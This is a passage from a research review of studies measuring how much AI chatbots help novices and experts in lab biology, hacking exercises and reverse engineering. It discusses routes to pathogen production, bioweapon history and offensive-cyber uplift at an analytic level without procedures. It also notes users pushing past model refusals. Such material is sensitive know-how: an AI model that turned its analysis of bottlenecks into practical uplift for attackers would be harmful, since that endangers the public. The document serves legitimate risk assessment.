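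Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could repeat a task as often as they liked, but they could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Novices in this trial had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological sciences. Their average score on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience was below 5. Many knew some biology, so they resemble the people with basic technical backgrounds in AI companies' safety rules more closely than the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study do.

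### Success rates

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table shows these results next to the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Expected without AI | Expected with AI | Actual without AI | Actual with AI |
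|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Participants with AI also did slightly better at measuring liquids (82% against 78%) and genetic material (10% against 7%). No difference on a single task was statistically significant among all participants.

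Too few people finished the core tasks to estimate the size of AI's effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success this rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

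Cell culture provides better evidence, because more than half the participants succeeded at it. The success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with AI, which just missed the usual standard for significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was about 17 points and was significant (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A two-sided test would give P-values about twice as large, so this is moderate evidence at best. Participants with AI also reached the goal about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

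The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before seeing the results. They estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed without AI, about 28% would succeed with it, though anything from 15% to 52% is plausible. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. The best guess is therefore a modest gain, and a very large one is unlikely for people like these using models from mid-2025.

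Many specialists had expected AI to help more. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) forecast that 12% of participants without AI and 27% of those with it would finish the core tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift.

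### More progress but no more finishers

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and producing a first acceptable sample. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of these steps. The exception was the last step of DNA assembly. For each task, the researchers estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

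The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 tosses of a coin. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to lead at every later step. The AI group also led partly because its members were readier to start. In DNA assembly, they submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

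The results for the steps and the main outcome can still both be right. Active Site explains in its summary of the trial that only people who succeeded at all three core tasks counted as finishers, and that with so few finishers, one or two lucky people could swing the result. If one more person with AI and one fewer without it had finished, the AI group would have led five to four.

The AI group lost its lead at DNA assembly. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine without it, but only four of those fourteen also completed DNA assembly, compared with five of the nine. The researchers supplied what virus production required, so participants could succeed at that task without assembling their own DNA and still fail the main measure. In a real project, each stage supplies the next, so a gain at one stage helps little if another stops nearly everyone.

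The trial differs from a real project in other ways. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which would make the work easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But participants had only eight weeks of half-days, with no reading at home, and a determined person could take longer.

### How people used the models

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though some hardly used the models at all. Cell culture was the only task with enough successes to test whether heavier use helped, and heavier users did not do significantly better at it. The estimate is imprecise, since one standard deviation more use could have lowered the odds of success by about 30% or nearly tripled them. People who are stuck may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking. The result still suggests that access to the models was not the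 main limit, because participants could have asked more and many chose not to.

Both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource. A video can show how an experienced person holds a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because participants could choose among several models and YouTube was compared with each one separately.

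Between the second and the eighth week, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's loss of confidence to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the work.

Reasoning ability predicted success more clearly than anything participants did with the models. Each additional standard deviation on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with nearly twice the odds of success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.91). The success rates imply an odds ratio of about 1.8 for access to AI, roughly the same as for scoring one standard deviation higher on the test. Stronger and weaker reasoners seem to have benefited about equally from AI, whereas in Google's tutoring trial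 the stronger students gained most.

Prior biology experience did not significantly change the effect of AI either. The benefit was smaller for people with more experience, which is consistent with Prediction 1, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.27). Everyone in the trial was also a novice at laboratory work, and comparing people with no experience to people with two weeks of it cannot show how much AI would help someone with ten years of experience.

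### Failures that began on the computer

At first sight, the DNA assembly results suggest that novices know what to do but fail because they lack manual skill. Of the 77 participants with AI, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026, undermines this interpretation. The researchers read participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many participants credited with requesting the right pieces of DNA had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones.

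The reanalysis therefore counted what each person used in the last attempt before giving up or running out of time:

| Outcome for participants with AI | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 33 used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Only these 29 could have succeeded at the hands-on stage, and 12 did. Counting only them, the success rate at that stage is 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Thirty-one people failed to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which requires careful analysis but no manual skill, while 17 failed at the hands-on stage.

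As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose wrongly may have been less careful workers in general and might have failed at the bench anyway. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Those 25 would be 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who succeeded. More than half of those who had the right pieces and method still failed, so the hands-on work remained a serious obstacle.

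The conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice at this stage. Joe Torres of Active Site, quoted in The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), recalled that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". It is less clear how much the advice reduced the number of successes, because the reanalysis covers only the AI group, and people in the internet group may have chosen the wrong pieces just as often. The original trial found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the reanalysis showed that this measure is flawed.

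Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that 2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. Both improvements should help novices in particular. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger uplift even if its participants were no better at using AI.

Suppose a newer model had solved the whole DNA assembly problem, while everything else in the trial stayed the same. The 14 people with AI who produced the virus would then all have finished the core tasks, raising the success rate from 5.2% to 18%, almost three times the internet group's rate. This rough estimate overstates the benefit of better assembly advice, because no written advice could make all 14 succeed at the bench, but it leaves out any improvement in the other two tasks. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026, and Torres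 has said that the team is especially interested in people skilled at getting the most out of models.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial that came before Active Site's results. The ten participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

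On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Laboratory tests then confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without it. With groups this small, all these differences could easily be due to chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced the gap, because those who got stuck most often had the most to gain.

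The study's observations are more useful than its totals. In an early version, participants used a model that could watch through a camera and talk to them. Most found it distracting and went back to reading text. It also invented equipment details, and confidently told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but participants complained that its answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work.

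That complaint complicates the expertise reversal effect, because unnecessary detail held back complete beginners rather than experts. An explanation can evidently be too long for a novice in the middle of an experiment, even if the same text would be helpful the evening before.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Active Site's result revived an old argument about whether written instructions can ever make an untrained person dangerous. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, is the best-known defender of the view that they cannot. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that every new biotechnology since the 1980s has prompted warnings that skill would soon stop mattering, and that the people who give these warnings confuse access to information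 with the ability to use it.

The main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make it until members of the original team came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions then took another three years. The whole effort took five years, and the final product differed from the original. The staff were trained and had complete instructions, so the example suggests that a novice with a chatbot would do far worse.

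Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that tacit knowledge includes more than unwritten tips that a better tool could record. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not notice that they do something in a way that matters. Some exists only in a team, where no single member knows everything the group can do, and it can disappear when the team breaks up. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A written explanation cannot include what its author does not know, and a person working alone has no team to learn from.

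SecureBio's reply came in October 2026, a week before the reanalysis. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle but object to treating all practical knowledge as equally hard to acquire. They estimate how long a beginner would need for different kinds:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
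| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They think the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic skills. They point out that US universities award more than 130,000 degrees in the biological sciences a year, that thousands of students enter an annual competition to engineer living organisms, and that some teenagers have done gene editing at home. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures still work when done a little clumsily.

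Most of these students had teachers, though, so their success shows only that people can learn the skills with supervision. Active Site's trial is better evidence on whether people can learn them alone from text, and it partly supports SecureBio. Without a teacher, half the participants learned to measure liquids with the required accuracy within about three days, whether or not they had AI. Half of those with AI succeeded at cell culture within about a month, compared with about six and a half weeks for the internet group. Hong and colleagues note that the high success rate challenges the assumption that cell culture is hard to learn without a mentor.

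In the same trial, more than half the people in each group managed cell culture, but only about 6% of all participants finished the three core tasks. Performing the techniques was much easier than combining them with correct choices of materials and methods.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The three years that Stepnogorsk needed for adaptation fit SecureBio's own estimate of months to years for that kind of skill. They disagree about which skills a dangerous project needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is writing about a weapon that has to survive processing, large-scale production and release, whereas Jia and colleagues are discussing how someone might produce a pathogen in the first place. Both could be right about their own case. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* is closer to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position. It describes the move from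 design to physical work as a significant pinch point, and tacit knowledge as an often overlooked part of it.

No ethical experiment can settle the question directly, because it would require novices to make something dangerous. The available evidence comes from safer tasks, so both sides have to argue about how far it applies to dangerous ones. SecureBio has the better case that an untrained person can learn routine laboratory techniques in weeks, but its claim that those techniques would be enough is much less certain. Active Site's participants worked with a harmless virus that is easier to produce than influenza, and nearly all of them still failed to complete the sequence.

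### Where novices gained most

A comparison between studies supports Prediction 3, that explanations help novices more with knowledge that can be put into words than with practised skill. Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 in favour of AI when novices answered written biology questions, using models from about the same period as those in Active Site's trial. The best result in that trial, for cell culture, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8. The studies had different participants and tasks, but the gap between the results is wide.

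In the trial, AI added almost 14 percentage points in cell culture, which depends on clean handling and a trained eye, and nothing in DNA assembly, where people had to analyse sequences on a computer. Hong and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern, with AI adding only 5 points in cell culture and 27 in DNA assembly. Their assumptions before the trial were much like Prediction 3.

Wrong advice explains at least part of this reversal. Participants easily obtained step-by-step instructions for cell culture, which were apparently good enough to use. For DNA assembly, they needed the model to analyse a particular set of sequences and recommend particular pieces, which the models often got wrong. The missing knowledge could have been put into words, but the models did not reliably supply it. Prediction 3 should therefore apply only when the model gets the missing knowledge right.

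Cell culture requires steady hands, but a beginner also has to know what to do on which day and what counts as a problem, and a model can explain both. Most laboratory tasks probably combine manual skill and knowledge in this way. A good explanation removes the difficulty of not knowing the procedure. After that, a person's progress depends on practice, unless a machine does the handling.

If models keep improving at analysis, the results should move closer to Prediction 3, with large gains on tasks like choosing the right pieces of DNA and smaller gains on manual work. The reanalysis suggests this change has already begun, but nobody has yet published a trial in which novices used 2026 models in a laboratory.

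### Unnoticed errors

Active Site's trial is good evidence for one half of Prediction 4, that novices fail to spot errors in an explanation. Participants could repeat DNA assembly as often as they liked and have their products checked within a day, but 27 of them were still using the wrong pieces in their last attempt. They could see from a failed experiment that something was wrong, but not what, and many probably blamed their own technique when the mistake was in the plan.

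The invented red button at Los Alamos confused people, but anyone could see that the machine had no such button. This fits the earlier evidence that people without specialist knowledge can catch mistakes by checking what is in front of them. The wrong piece of DNA, however, is a clear liquid in a small tube, just like the right one, so recognising that mistake requires knowing how the pieces fit together.

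These errors seem to have kept novices from a possible gain rather than leaving them much worse off than without AI. In DNA assembly, 16% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 18% of those without it, a difference well within chance. This is roughly the result to expect if most novices would have failed anyway. The errors would matter more for someone with too little money or material to try repeatedly.

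The trial included no experts, so the other half of Prediction 4, that errors set experts back less, remains untested. Hong and colleagues think trained researchers would judge the models' answers better and ask more precise questions, which they suggest is one reason models have helped scientists more than they helped these novices. An experienced molecular biologist would very likely have checked the proposed pieces against the target before starting lab work.

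Experts may also have an advantage beyond catching errors. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. One-sentence hints often showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. An experienced scientist could give such a hint while asking an ordinary question, but a novice would not know it was needed.

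## Novices and technical users attempting cyberattack exercises

Attacking a computer requires no manual skill beyond typing. The attacker works by reading and entering text, which a chatbot can produce, so a novice can copy its advice into the machine and often see within seconds whether it worked. If Prediction 3 is right that explanations help novices most where the missing knowledge can be put into words, they should help more here than in a laboratory.

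The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had eight hours. Those with AI used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out any advice themselves. The models are now well out of date. By December 2026, newer OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

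### Flags and attack chains

RAND used capture-the-flag exercises, a format from hacking contests. The organisers build a system with a deliberate weakness and hide a flag in it, usually a secret string of text. A player studies the files or probes the running system to find the weakness, then recovers the flag and submits it. Researchers like the format because they can tell whether an attempt succeeded by checking the submitted string, without relying on anyone's judgement.

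An attack chain joins several such problems into one operation, and the player needs the result of each stage, such as a password, to begin the next. RAND's three chains together covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each chain posed a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far people got as well as whether they finished.

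Finishing a chain is closer to the success threshold for a real attack than answering separate questions, because one missing link is enough to stop the player. It is still easier than a real attack, because a capture-the-flag exercise always has a solution and the player knows when they have found it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, contrast this with penetration testing, where testers have to choose which leads to follow and decide whether they have found anything that matters. RAND's target systems also had no defenders to notice an intruder and shut them out.

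RAND sorted the participants by skill and compared novices with a tier it calls technical participants. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, but the trial focused on people less skilled than expert attackers, and RAND describes both tiers as non-experts.

### Gains on the easiest chain

Novices gained more than technical participants in both completion and speed:

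| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed of finishers with AI, relative to finishers without | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody | Almost nobody |

These results agree with Prediction 1, that novices gain more from the same help. Absolute and relative gains also agree here, which is unusual. Novices almost certainly had a lower starting rate, and a group that starts lower and gains more points must also have the larger relative gain, because relative gain is 1 plus the absolute gain divided by the starting rate.

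Aguirre and colleagues nonetheless call the evidence limited. Neither speed figure was statistically significant, and the completion results generally weren't either. To see roughly why, suppose half the participants were novices, split evenly between AI and no AI, and about half of them finished the easiest chain. The margin of error on the novices' gain would then be about 22 points either way. The margin on the difference between the two tiers' gains would be about 31 points, compared with an observed difference of 13.

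A ceiling effect could also produce this pattern. Suppose AI raised the novices' completion rate from 30% to 48% and the technical participants' from 90% to 95%. (The starting rates are invented, but the gains are RAND's.) The odds of success would roughly double in both tiers. AI would have removed half of the technical participants' failures but only about a quarter of the novices', so by that measure the technical participants would have gained more. An exercise easy enough for novices to finish may have left technical participants little room to improve. A chain of moderate difficulty would have been more informative.

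The ceiling does not affect the speed figures, but they cover only people who finished. Working 2.2 times faster cuts the time needed by 55%, and working 1.4 times faster cuts it by 29%. The figures may understate the time saved, because a novice who would have needed ten hours without AI exceeds the eight-hour limit and counts as a failure.

One other small study gives some support to the same conclusion. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices attack exercises with either AI-written code or only the internet. Among those who completed tasks both ways, weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap between them and the best performers. Part of that improvement could have happened without AI, because people selected for low scores tend to do better next time anyway.

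### Getting started

Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, meaning that AI helps people get started and keep going. They distinguish it from execution uplift, which would raise a person's chances of success at every stage.

An invented chain of five questions shows the difference. Without AI, a novice has a 50% chance of solving the first question and an 80% chance of solving each later one they reach. In the onboarding version, AI raises the chance on the first question to 80% and leaves the later chances unchanged. In the execution version, it multiplies the chance on every question by 1.1. The table shows the share of novices who get past each question.

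| Question | Without AI | Onboarding uplift | Execution uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| 2 | 40% | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 32% | 51% | 43% |
| 4 | 26% | 41% | 37% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 33% |

With either onboarding or execution help, a third of the novices finish, so counting only finishers would not distinguish the two kinds of help. The lead on the first question is 30 points with onboarding help and 5 points with execution help. The results for RAND's novices looked more like those for onboarding help.

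An early lead may only reflect how hard the later questions are. If nearly everyone fails those, as happened on RAND's harder chains, a difference can show up only on the earlier ones, whatever kind of help the model gives. Comparing only the people who reached a given question would not fully solve the problem, because AI may help weaker novices get that far, and they would then make the AI group look worse from that point on. Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices who used AI were ahead on nearly every step but no more likely to finish the core tasks.

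The help beginners get from a model at the start of a task is roughly what one would expect from research on worked examples. Beginners have no mental framework for an unfamiliar system, but they can use a model to learn what kind of problem they face and what people usually try.

The similarity is weaker at later stages. Students in the classroom experiments stopped benefiting from guidance because they had learned the material, but RAND's novices were still failing the harder chains when they stopped making progress, so they had hardly outgrown the help. Sweller and Cooper's algebra students may be a closer match, since what they learned from examples helped them little with problems that had a different structure.

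RAND's novices also had access to the model throughout, and someone who copied every instruction without understanding any of it could have built the same early lead. Copying seems to be common. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 players, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour university contest in which they could use Claude models. Most said beforehand that they preferred to understand a suggested command fully before running it, but the median time between the model suggesting a command or code and the player reporting the result was 23 seconds. Players rejected less than 1% of the suggestions after looking at them, and even those who knew a lot about security tended to run them at once. Twenty-three seconds is too short to learn much from a stepwise explanation, so part of any uplift from a chatbot probably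 comes from output that is ready to run.

### Skill or persistence?

Aguirre and colleagues attribute onboarding uplift to "some combination of foundational skills and motivation", and the trial cannot separate the two. Motivation could plausibly account for much of the uplift. Someone who has never attempted such an exercise may make no progress for an hour and give up, whereas a chatbot can always suggest something else to try. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with AI were also more willing to start a task. Because of this possibility, RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

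If AI mainly kept people motivated, those who had it should have made more attempts without doing better on each one. Paying the control group extra to keep trying should also close much of the gap between the groups. Cognitive load theory predicts it would not, because a beginner can search for a long time and learn very little. Either experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

The university contest offers some indirect evidence, though every player could use AI, so there was no control group. Persistence helped beginners who used it to gather information. One player who reported no experience in any area of the contest kept asking the model for information and used the answers to set it new tasks. That player solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among people with no experience, but said afterwards that not knowing what to ask had been the greatest limitation.

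Other players persisted with little success. Some of the weakest teams gave the model a whole challenge, got a wrong answer, and gave it the same challenge again. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for inexperienced AI users in general. The challenge designer, who reviewed some of the conversations, saw beginners leave out information the model needed and then spend a long time on an approach that could not work. Motivation alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large uplift, though it probably contributes when people also learn something from the model.

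The distinction matters outside the trial because volunteers and criminals have different reasons to continue. An uplift that comes from motivation would add little to what determined attackers can do, since they need no encouragement. It would add more for people who are only idly curious, because they might otherwise soon lose interest.

### Refusals

In RAND's trial, the models refused to help half of the participants with AI at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. The biology trials by Anthropic and by Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safeguards. RAND's estimates are therefore closer than theirs to what a member of the public would have got from a commercial chatbot in 2025, but they probably understate how much the same models could have helped someone they never refused.

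Refusals may also affect some users more than others. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in conversations with people who had little or no experience using AI for security problems, though they were only a little over half of the participants. These people were not necessarily new to security itself. It is speculative, but if the same thing happened in RAND's trial, and novices there were also less used to AI, refusals would have held novices back more than technical participants, and the novices' advantage in uplift without safeguards would be larger than 13 points.

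### The harder chains

Almost no novices finished a harder chain, with or without AI. A simple reading of Prediction 3 implies that AI would help novices on the harder chains as well as the easy one, because the exercises required no manual skill.

The models may not have known the answers, which would be the same problem novices had with DNA assembly. Sperisen and colleagues later found that newer models working as agents could solve every one of RAND's exercises in under an hour. That improvement could be due to the better models or to the agents doing most of the work themselves.

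Alternatively, computer security may have its own tacit knowledge. Experienced practitioners notice when a system responds oddly, and they know which leads to drop. In the university contest, one high-scoring team told the model that a delay in a server's replies looked deliberate. A weaker team gave it commands or their output with much less context. A model can explain why such a delay matters once someone points it out, but a novice may not know to mention it.

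The results are compatible with Prediction 3 but do not strongly support it. Novices gained most at the start, where the knowledge they lacked was probably the most basic and the easiest to explain. But when nearly everyone fails, it is impossible to tell whether people lacked practised judgement or the right advice.

Prediction 2, that experts gain nothing from an explanation or do worse with it, remains untested here. The technical participants' small gain of 5 points could be the beginning of an expertise reversal, but a ceiling effect would explain it just as well, and people with some technical training are not experts. Professionals can benefit from some forms of AI. Yu and colleagues paired 40 penetration testers by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Most had tested independently for a sustained period or had extensive experience. The tester with AI scored higher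 in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the best individual score belonged to someone working without it. But the agent carried out much of the work, so the result is weak evidence on whether experts benefit from reading explanations. A better test would give novices and experts the same explanatory help with the same task. One experiment came close to this with reverse engineering, which is the work of finding out what a program does without its source code.

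## Novices and experts analysing the same software

Programmers write software as source code, with names and comments that help a reader see what each part is for. A compiler turns this into machine instructions and normally drops the comments and most of the names. Reverse engineers work backwards from the compiled program, usually with a decompiler, which reconstructs readable code but assigns new names in place of the missing ones. A function (a block of code that does one job) named "decrypt" in the source code may appear as "sub_2609", with variables named v4, v5 and v6.

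Defenders use reverse engineering to find out what malware does, investigate break-ins and check software whose source code is secret. Attackers use it to remove copy protection and find flaws they can exploit. Both need much the same skill, which takes years to develop.

### One program with AI and one without

*Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues (February 2026), reported an experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person analysed two programs, one of which, chosen at random, came with AI help. One program imitated a server that handles requests from other computers, and the other stored encrypted files. Each had fewer than 500 lines of code and a weakness that exposed a protected file. Participants could read the code but not run it, and had to explain in writing how someone could get at the file. The 96 sessions took 109 hours in total.

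The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes taken. Most of the results use this understanding rate.

Participants classified themselves as novices or experts. Experts reported an average of six years of experience and novices two, so many of the novices were partly trained. The labels still reflected a difference in skill, since experts averaged 4.8 points across all their sessions and novices 3.1.

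The AI help came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now about two years old. Participants could right-click on a function and choose from six kinds of help, or type their own questions into a chat window. The table shows how often they used each kind and how that use related to their understanding.

| Kind of help | Times used | Link with understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a function | 625 | Positive if the person then renamed or relabelled the function |
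| New name for a function | 328 | None found |
| New names for variables | 287 | Positive if the person then renamed the function |
| Notes on a standard library function | 84 | None found |
| Identification of a known algorithm | 84 | None found |
| Free chat | 75 | None found |
| Search for vulnerabilities | 34 | Negative |

The summaries were typically short explanations of existing code. In one example from the conference slides by Basque and colleagues, a dense block of arithmetic was summarised in one sentence as a function that decrypts data with a particular well-known cipher. Such a summary falls short of a stepwise explanation of how to solve the whole challenge, but it gives beginners knowledge that experts often already have.

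### How much novices gained

With AI, novices' understanding rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a reported improvement of 98.55% (P = 0.03). Experts improved only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Novices with AI were not significantly slower to understand the programs than experts, whether or not the experts used AI.

This is the most direct support so far for Prediction 1, that novices gain more than experts from the same help. Both groups had the same tasks and tool, and the novices gained more in both absolute and relative terms.

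The 98% figure is much less precise than it looks. Basque and colleagues give no confidence interval, but a P-value of 0.03 means that the estimated gain is only about 2.2 times its standard error, so the true improvement could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 190%. Elsewhere, the paper gives novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would reduce the gain to about 17%. But 0.06 is probably a mislabelled average of sessions with and without AI, because the scores reported beside it match the averages for all sessions.

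A significant gain for novices and a non-significant one for experts do not prove that novices gained more, and the paper does not test the difference. If experts had gained nothing and their results were as variable as the novices', the difference between the two gains would have a P-value of about 0.12. Any gain among experts would weaken the evidence further.

The novices also varied widely around their average. When participants used AI, novices made up five of the ten with the highest understanding rates and nine of the ten with the lowest. The top ten averaged 0.17 points a minute and the bottom ten 0.02. If the five novices at the top were typical of the top ten, they accounted for about half of the novices' combined rate. AI may therefore have brought a few novices up to expert level or beyond while leaving many others far behind.

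A rate can also rise because people stop sooner. Someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who scores 7 in 80 minutes, but only the second person understands most of the program. The score would be more informative than the rate for judging whether someone could complete a harmful task, but the paper does not report how much novices' scores rose with AI.

### Which explanations helped

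Participants used a summary and then named the function themselves 154 times, and those who did this more often tended to have higher understanding rates. Labels that participants added by hand, such as names and comments, were also associated with higher scores, but labels that the model inserted were not. With AI, the average number of labels rose from 41 to 67 among novices and from 54 to 84 among experts, but many of the extra labels seem to have been clutter.

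Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name for a function makes people decide what it does, and that they skip this step when the model supplies the name. Teachers use self-explanation prompts for a similar reason. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who already understand a function find it easier to name.

People who usually finished asking about a function on their first visit to it also scored faster, averaging 0.13 points a minute compared with 0.08 for AI users in general. The best performers asked roughly half as many questions per function as the worst. This pattern resembles the early advantage of novices in RAND's hacking trial. However, people who understand a function straight away have no reason to ask about it again later, so the pattern may partly reflect skill or easier code.

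These results mostly pool novices and experts, so we can't tell from them which kinds of help suited each group. Novices may have done better here than in some other trials partly because they needed less skill at prompting. The researchers had written the prompts behind the six menu options, and participants used the chat window for only 5% of their requests, so a novice could get a useful summary without knowing how to ask for one. People with more experience of using AI for reverse engineering did no better with it than people with less.

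The models were strongest on standard algorithms, which textbooks and websites describe in detail. They named 85% of these functions correctly, compared with 66% for people. The paper reports this difference as significant but gives a P-value of 0.4, presumably a typo for 0.04. On the other functions, the models got 57% right and people 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This pattern fits Prediction 3, that explanations help novices most where the missing knowledge can be put into words. A beginner who has never seen a cipher can learn its name from one sentence, but it is harder to learn from a summary which parts of a program to ignore. With or without AI, novices kept returning to a long function that had no bearing on the solution. Basque and colleagues take this as a sign that experts' skill saved them from wasting time on it. But the paper doesn't report novices'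 gains on standard and custom code separately, so this supports the prediction only indirectly.

### False leads

The option to search for vulnerabilities was the only kind of help associated with lower understanding scores. After the model suggested a serious flaw in the server program that did not exist, three participants described it in their answers. They spent more than three times the average time on the functions involved. According to the conference slides, all three handed in wrong solutions early.

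The researchers counted three cases among 1,517 requests, but they included only false claims that reached someone's written solution. Participants rejected others, including one expert who recalled the model reporting a memory error that was not there. The total number of false answers is therefore higher than three, but unknown.

AI did not clearly make people more likely to misunderstand the programs overall. Twenty of the 96 written solutions contained a misunderstanding, and half of those came from sessions without AI. According to a summary by EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, AI suggestions caused false leads in about 20% of sessions, but the paper's count does not support this.

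Prediction 4 is that errors harm novices more than experts. EURECOM reports almost the opposite, in that experts often followed false reports of vulnerabilities and were among the people most affected. The paper does not specify whether the three people with false flaws in their solutions were novices or experts, and three cases would be too few for a comparison. A professional may also take a reported flaw more seriously, because investigating such reports is part of the job.

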